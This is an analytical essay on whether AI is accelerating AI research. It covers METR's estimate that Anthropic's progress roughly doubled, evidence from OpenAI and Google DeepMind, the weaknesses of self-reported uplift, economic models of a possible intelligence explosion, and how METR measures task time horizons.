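Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and counts of merged code. Anthropic occasionally withheld information it considered too sensitive and dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between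 safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR's estimated doubling is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The team limited the estimate to well-specified tasks and said that a speedup nearer 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team was not unanimous and that it worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models.

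### How METR measured the acceleration

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A model that Anthropic never released was dated to the day most employees could start using it. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, a 1.9-fold speedup would raise that to 19 points, or nearly two years of progress in one.

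| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's published figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

Anthropic had published the figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR had data from newer models. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. These newer models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. Without them, a sceptic could argue that Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that progress then continued at its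 old rate.

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about how to build the index, which may be larger. For example, a rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is a small improvement if the remaining tasks are only slightly harder than the others, and a big one if they are much harder. Depending on how difficulty is assumed to vary, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR found most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

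Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for why the figure drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. Anthropic's index may have understated its earlier models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, which would favour the lower figure. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be a poor basis for comparison, which would favour the higher figure.

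A near-doubling in the pace of progress can come from a new training method. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it should already include most of that change. But if Anthropic was slower than its rivals to benefit from reasoning models, its baseline would be low, and some of its later acceleration would be catching up with them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

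METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. Either would make 1.9 too high as a measure of general progress. But some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful models were becoming in practice.

### What METR thinks is causing it

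METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration is much less certain, and applies only to October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster progress began.

AI was mostly helping people do research rather than doing it on its own. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much AI had contributed. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

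METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the following 12 months, such as a shortage of data, training compute, experimental compute or new algorithmic ideas. It found no strong evidence of one. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

The public can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted parts of it, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would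 give away commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but the 80% figure remains METR's judgement about data that nobody else outside the company has seen.

Anthropic's earlier statements are some evidence that it was not exaggerating for investors. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

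But Anthropic also had a reason to report a figure below 2. As Cotra describes the company's safety policy, AI counts as having dramatically accelerated progress once capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

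### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has more about how researchers use AI than about how fast the models improve. By mid-August, the company's median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using over $7,000. Agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked before June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

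An agent running for a day may produce much less than a researcher does in a day. The agent might spend hours pursuing a bad idea, or ten agents might try the same problem. In the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote.

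The evidence that AI was removing some delays is better. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main support channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had absorbed those requests. One support team stopped holding office hours. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. The company said its overall progress would probably not increase as quickly as these figures.

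More relevantly, a later survey by OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. That is a large sacrifice, but much smaller than the trades implied by Anthropic's self-reports.

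Google DeepMind's evidence points to a smaller effect. In October, according to Decrypt, the company said that AI was writing most of its production code but had not significantly accelerated its progress. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to organisational investment and more computing power.

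This is the closest comparison with METR's findings, because both concern the growth of a company's internal index. The difference may be real. An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, judged Google's models substantially worse than Anthropic's at coding and machine learning research, and guessed that AI was speeding up Google much less. It also said many of Google's researchers might have been using Anthropic's models under a computing deal.

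By the end of November, Google DeepMind was describing its progress differently. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the lab, said in an interview reported by The News International that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been describing a change since the October report, or counting any help from AI as self-improvement. The October figures are better evidence because they measured the rate of progress, though they may be out of date.

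### Why self-reports mislead

In October, Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 12 in informal Slack polls, which they answered by clicking emoji. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

METR had good reason to be wary, because it had measured such an error before. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers could use AI on some software tasks but not on others. The programmers thought AI was making them faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown was uncertain, though their belief in a speed-up was probably wrong.

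AI has improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how much it helps programmers now. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning programmers and 4% less for new recruits. Kokotajlo drew on these figures in August when he considered an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Both confidence intervals included zero effect, though METR thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI than they had in early 2025.

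Even careful employees can overestimate uplift. Suppose a researcher uses AI to run ten experiments in a day, each of which would have taken her a day to set up without it. She might honestly report an uplift of 10. But without AI she would have run only the best one or two. If the others were unlikely to teach her much, her research has sped up by far less than ten times.

People may also generalise from their best days. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours with AI, and thinks it would have taken a full working week without it. He knows this fivefold uplift doesn't apply to all of his work, but he might still be tempted to answer "5" in a survey. He also suspects that the wording of the question affects the answers, because people who say they are 12 times as productive might not say they are 1,100% more productive.

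In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a more demanding survey question, which compares the benefit of AI with that of extra working time. A "serial labor acceleration" of 4 means that a company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, as in Cotra's time warp. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic was getting a fourfold benefit of this kind in the spring, when the company's survey reported a fourfold gain.

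METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's more formal surveys in its review of the company's February risk report, objecting to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the framing of the questions.

Counting code is a way to measure the speedup without asking people about it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

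Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the code still implies an uplift of more than 2, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. A simplified example shows the effect of less concise code. Suppose code accounts for 40% of the value of research, and a researcher's other work stays the same. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much research. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the uplift falls to 4^0.4, or about 1.7.

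AI can speed up engineering much more than it speeds up overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. On 22 November he wrote that he had become less comfortable with that view and didn't expect superintelligence in 2027. One of his reasons is that the findings concern only AI research, so they should not change the minds of people who doubt the later step from a SAR to AI that can do everything else.

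Tadepalli's other objections concern the acceleration itself. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, so he thinks Anthropic's experimental compute has very probably grown faster than its old trend. Using Greenblatt's model, he calculates that experimental compute at twice its trend level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped researchers no more than before.

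This would cut Cotra's estimate of the necessary uplift from about 10 to about 5. In her model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend halves the labour needed for any given pace of discovery, so tripling the pace would take four and a half times the labour instead of nine.

METR may have taken this into account. It had data on many of Anthropic's inputs and considered whether experimental compute might become a bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for its estimate of AI's share. Part of the disagreement is about what should count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused some of the resulting progress. But those chips cost money, and the company can't keep doubling their number as easily as it can give its staff a better coding model.

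Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, which also gives some support to Tadepalli. If companies are spending much more on chips and staff, progress can accelerate without researchers becoming several times as productive. But the finding covers spending on AI in general, so it can't show how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra spending.

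Tadepalli also argues that the self-reports imply absurd trades. Even an uplift of 7 would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing the best AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. The table extends his calculation to other levels of uplift, using assumptions that reproduce his figures. These are that research speeds up with the square root of headcount, because people duplicate work and must coordinate, and that researchers' speed matters slightly more than compute (with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45).

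| Uplift from AI | Share of researchers worth giving up to keep it | Share of experimental compute worth giving up to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 95% |

The OpenAI researchers' answers, 40% of headcount or 30% of compute, fit the first row. Tadepalli calculates that an uplift of 1.3 would make overall progress only 1.10–1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be only a little larger.

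OpenAI's survey somewhat understates AI's contribution compared with the higher estimates, because it asked researchers to compare the best current AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Their answers therefore leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. This matters less for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025, which depends on how much more AI helps now than it did then. But the survey is also another kind of self-report, from a different company, and researchers may find it hard to imagine working with 40% fewer colleagues.

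The trades in the bottom rows also do not disprove the high estimates. Cotra accepts that an uplift of 10 is extraordinary and says that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research as much by hiring any number of people. If so, her estimate should imply giving up a very large share of staff. The formula also becomes unreliable at such extremes. A company with 1,000 researchers that lost 98% of them would have 20 left, who could hardly supervise all of its experiments, however fast they worked. The better reason to doubt the figure of 12 is that it comes from an emoji poll.

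Roughly combined, Tadepalli's two explanations would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, with extra experimental compute contributing a factor of 1.24 and AI's help to researchers a factor of 1.11. That matches METR's estimate when it included other developers' models, but it is well short of the 1.9 estimate and slightly below the bottom of that estimate's 95% interval. His account therefore works well if the true acceleration is near the low end of METR's range. If the pace of progress has doubled, something else must explain a large part of the increase, and a bigger uplift from AI is the obvious candidate.

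Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. He had thought that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but Google's newest Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks. If using AI for research were decisive, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. He accepts that Google's internal models are probably still behind its rivals', though the gap between public models has narrowed a lot in six months.

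Google's own explanation for Argon suggests that a company with enough chips can catch up with a rival even if AI is speeding up the rival's research. Google's recovery is therefore good evidence that AI's help doesn't yet guarantee a lasting lead, but weak evidence of how much AI is helping Anthropic. Figures for the growth of Anthropic's experimental compute since October 2025 would be more informative. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its rate of progress within weeks, but he didn't say whether it would include those figures.

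## Whether faster AI research would feed on itself

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, that would lead to an intelligence explosion only if better AI kept adding research capacity faster than the remaining ideas got harder to find.

The statistician I. J. Good left this condition out when he introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even full automation isn't enough for an explosion unless this condition is met.

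Many technologies help produce more of themselves without causing explosive growth. Iron tools, for example, help people mine and smelt iron. An OpenAI employee calls this weak recursion in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026).

### How returns to research decide the outcome

Most of the argument is about r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software quality doubles when a company can get the same result with half the computing power. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, counted, for example, in researcher-years.

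Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software quality doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra researchers gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers finish it in 11% less time. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.38 times as much work, and twice as many researchers need 19% more time.

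| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years 2 months |
| 1 | The same | 2 years 6 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1 year 7 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

The long-run outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1, but the early stages look much alike. The first three doublings take about 8 months if r is 1.2 and about 11 months if it is 0.8. Few people would call even the slower case a stall, because software would still double ten times, becoming about a thousand times better, in just over six years without any new chips.

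These figures assume that r never changes, that twice as many automated researchers do twice as much useful work, and that nobody has to wait for an experiment. If the researchers duplicate some of each other's work, doubling times shorten or lengthen more gradually. The dividing line stays at r = 1 if the estimate of r accounts for the duplication.

The model also treats more researchers as a substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much AI would speed up research. Smarter AIs might help far more than extra copies would, but intelligence may also be much harder to double than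 efficiency.

### What researchers have estimated

Nobody can measure r in a company where AI does all the research, because no such company exists. Researchers instead compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) did this with figures for OpenAI after it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute is given two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year, so the estimate of r is just under 1.

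When they measured effort by counting published papers instead, their estimate for language models was 1.89. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gave a range from 1 to 4, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a central figure of 1.2. The lowest central estimate comes from a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and two colleagues, summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Chess has unusually good data because ratings show how strong the programs were at each date.

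| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, counting papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

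All but one of the ranges include 1, though they are not all the same kind of interval. Collecting more such estimates may not help much, since they share the same problems. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which came largely from computer vision. Figures for OpenAI alone leave out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate of r.

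Uncertainty about software progress is an even bigger problem. To estimate r, Tadepalli combines four estimates of that progress and divides the result by the growth in AI companies' staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Used separately, the four would give very different values of r. The computing cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, which would make r about 1.4. The computing power needed for pretraining has halved every 8.4 months, which would make r about 1.15.

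A third estimate would make r only about 0.1. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only a 2.6-fold gain came from changes that do not depend on the scale of training. If companies need ever more chips to benefit from better algorithms, a feedback loop on fixed hardware will soon die out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock, they might have found different ones.

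Dividing by staff alone also inflates the result. Counting experimental compute as research effort too, with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and weights, lowers Tadepalli's 1.07 to 0.8.

Tadepalli adds a condition to the simple model, that AI must take over research tasks fast enough to keep the remaining human work from slowing everything down. Using METR's time horizons, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did 40% of the research, they would do 16% after one doubling and about 6% after two. This estimate assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. But deciding which project to cancel may take an experienced researcher only ten minutes and still be among the last things that AI learns to do well.

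Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence and the data are poor. The condition on r failed more often than the one on automation. Better data on efficiency would remove more of the uncertainty than better data on everything else combined.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

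Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it stood in September 2026. They estimate that raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. If r is 1, finding those algorithms takes about 15% more cumulative research, so the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate how much productivity has risen so far, they compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no uplift at the time of the first model and a fourfold uplift by the second, the figure from Anthropic's spring survey. That works out to a 9% gain per point, but they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

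Naam used the same model to claim that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, but 15% is only 1.7 times 9%. A lower uplift could easily explain the difference. If the uplift were between 1.3 and 1.6 instead of 4, the shortfall would be five- to ninefold.

An average over 16 points may also understate how strong the loop is now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that the loop could strengthen because, as AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of 12. If uplift really tripled from 4 to 12 over less than about seven index points, the gain per point was above the threshold. But the figure of 12 comes from an emoji poll, and research speeds up less than individual researchers do.

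### How much a shortage of experiments would matter

How far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A common way to model it is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights, it is:

R = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is the speed of research, L is labour and E is experimental compute. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E). If L and E both start at 1, ten times as much labour gives 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8 times the speed, and even unlimited labour would only double it. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × E, which is the version Cotra used, and ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the speed.

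| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on the speed of research, which is why many writers treat 1 as the crucial threshold. How far σ falls below 1 also matters. At 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the original speed, so the feedback loop could accelerate research enormously before reaching it. At 0.5 the ceiling would be much lower, and automation would do much less to overcome a chip shortage.

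Even if σ is exactly 1, where there is no ceiling, the need for experiments weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what OpenAI spends on research. Extra labour then has only a third of the effect it would have if research needed nothing else, so they divide their estimates of r by three. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates are also below 1 after the division. If σ is well above 1, labour can eventually replace compute almost entirely, and the original estimates apply.

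Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress could keep accelerating if better AI brought in enough revenue to pay for more compute and data, even if software improvements alone could not sustain the acceleration. This loop would be slower than one driven by software alone, because companies would have to earn the money and build the data centres.

### Why attempts to measure the elasticity disagree

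In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their estimate depends on how much a company increases its compute per employee when labour becomes more expensive relative to compute. If the relative price of labour doubles, σ is 1 if the company doubles its compute per employee and 2 if it quadruples it.

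They got two opposite answers. When they treated compute as the input, σ was 2.58, which would mean researchers can easily replace compute. The estimate was high because the companies had bought far more compute per employee as chips became much cheaper relative to staff.

Then they treated the number of near-frontier experiments as the input and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The result reverses because the compute used for the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper. If a company's best model takes a hundred times as much compute as the last one, an experiment at a similar scale also needs a hundred times as much. Near-frontier experiments therefore became more expensive relative to staff, but companies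 didn't replace them with people.

The data behind the second answer are especially weak, although it is reasonable to think that experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments, the quantity they wanted to study, constant from year to year. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't affect the estimate if the true fraction had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

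The first estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

Labour and compute have both grown quickly, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to past progress. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while effective labour grew 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If labour produced all the improvement, r would be between 2.3 and 3, but if hardware produced it all, adding researchers would do almost nothing.

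A company could separate the two by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover, as Ho and Whitfill suggest. This experiment would be expensive, and hardly anyone outside the largest companies could afford to test the results at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper survey, in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI's researchers have answered a similar question about giving up colleagues or compute, but such modest trades reveal little about what a hundred times as much labour would do.

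### Whether AI could get by with fewer experiments

Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If that continues, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu reply that an algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also lets the company train a better model with the same chips. Researchers then want to test ideas at the new frontier, which takes as much hardware as before. The number of frontier experiments therefore stays the same, but it would have to grow for AI research to keep accelerating itself.

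AI researchers might avoid frontier experiments by learning more from small ones. If they could predict a large model's performance from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would take. A single improvement of this kind would be a huge advantage, but progress would keep accelerating only if AI kept getting better at predicting from small experiments. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found suggest that this could be difficult, because an innovation that hardly helps a small model can be very valuable in a large one.

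AI could also choose its experiments better. If one experiment in ten currently produces useful information, perfect choices would yield ten times as many useful results from the same chips. Further gains would require experiments more informative than today's best. An optimist can reply that a tenfold gain would already be dramatic, and that nobody knows how informative a well-designed experiment can be.

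Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost halves, perhaps within weeks, and then stops falling until somebody improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster on existing chips. If the low-level code already uses 50% of what the chips can do, better code can at most double the models' speed. A few months of rapid progress would therefore be weak evidence that the feedback loop could sustain itself.

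*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction and repetition will grow as companies add agents and compute, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. This is plausible, but it depends on how large the losses are. The formula for r already allows for diminishing returns, and r can still be above 1.

### How fast and how far an explosion could go

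When r is above 1, the doublings in the simple model get shorter without limit. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes three months, software becomes infinitely good after just over ten months. Nobody expects this to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that it would require the time per round of self-improvement to shrink towards zero, however large the gains from each round. If training and testing a new model always take at least a month, a company can complete at most twelve rounds a year.

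Each of those twelve rounds could still bring a bigger improvement than the last. Ord considers the default form of an explosion to be growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. So although a minimum time per round rules out infinite progress in a finite time, several years' worth of progress could still happen in one year.

Researchers also disagree about how long the loop could run. Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect an improvement of at least several factors of ten. If algorithms would otherwise become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of ordinary progress, and a thousandfold gain equals more than six. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median scenario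 in the research behind *AI 2027*.

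## Whether test results carry over to real work

In METR's latest tests, the best public models finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents working alone failed nearly two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Much of the evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes from test scores, so it matters why these results are so different.

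### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals in those fields to do the tasks as quickly as possible and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each AI attempts every task six times.

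METR fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs, and reads the 50% and 80% horizons off it. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the two horizons were about 16 hours and 4 hours. Those figures give the curve a simple form, where t is the number of hours a person needs:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t/16)

| Chance of success | Length of task for a skilled person |
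|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 50 minutes |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 20% | 64 hours |

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% is a low bar and that people can learn nothing about reliability from a graph based on it. The table supports him, since an employer who needed 95% reliability could hand over only jobs of under an hour. But METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks a model can do will therefore get much better results than the average suggests.

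The horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) calculated in March that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not tell where its limit was. Human times for long tasks were another weak point, because as of January METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

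*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's measurements using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or just under five months at that pace. Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview, so progress on this kind of task shows no sign of a stall.

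Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic, and the sample of people too small and biased, for the results to show much about jobs. The objection to the sample matters less for the trend. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

METR largely agrees about the tasks. They are self-contained, a computer can score them, and none involves working with other people. METR rated their "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts notes that tasks from the two main test sets averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

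### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published figures on how its agents perform on tasks that its researchers give them. From March to October 2026, the share the agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models.

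In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail most half-day tasks when working alone, because an intern can ask for help. Claims about how long a task an AI can complete therefore depend heavily on how much supervision it gets.

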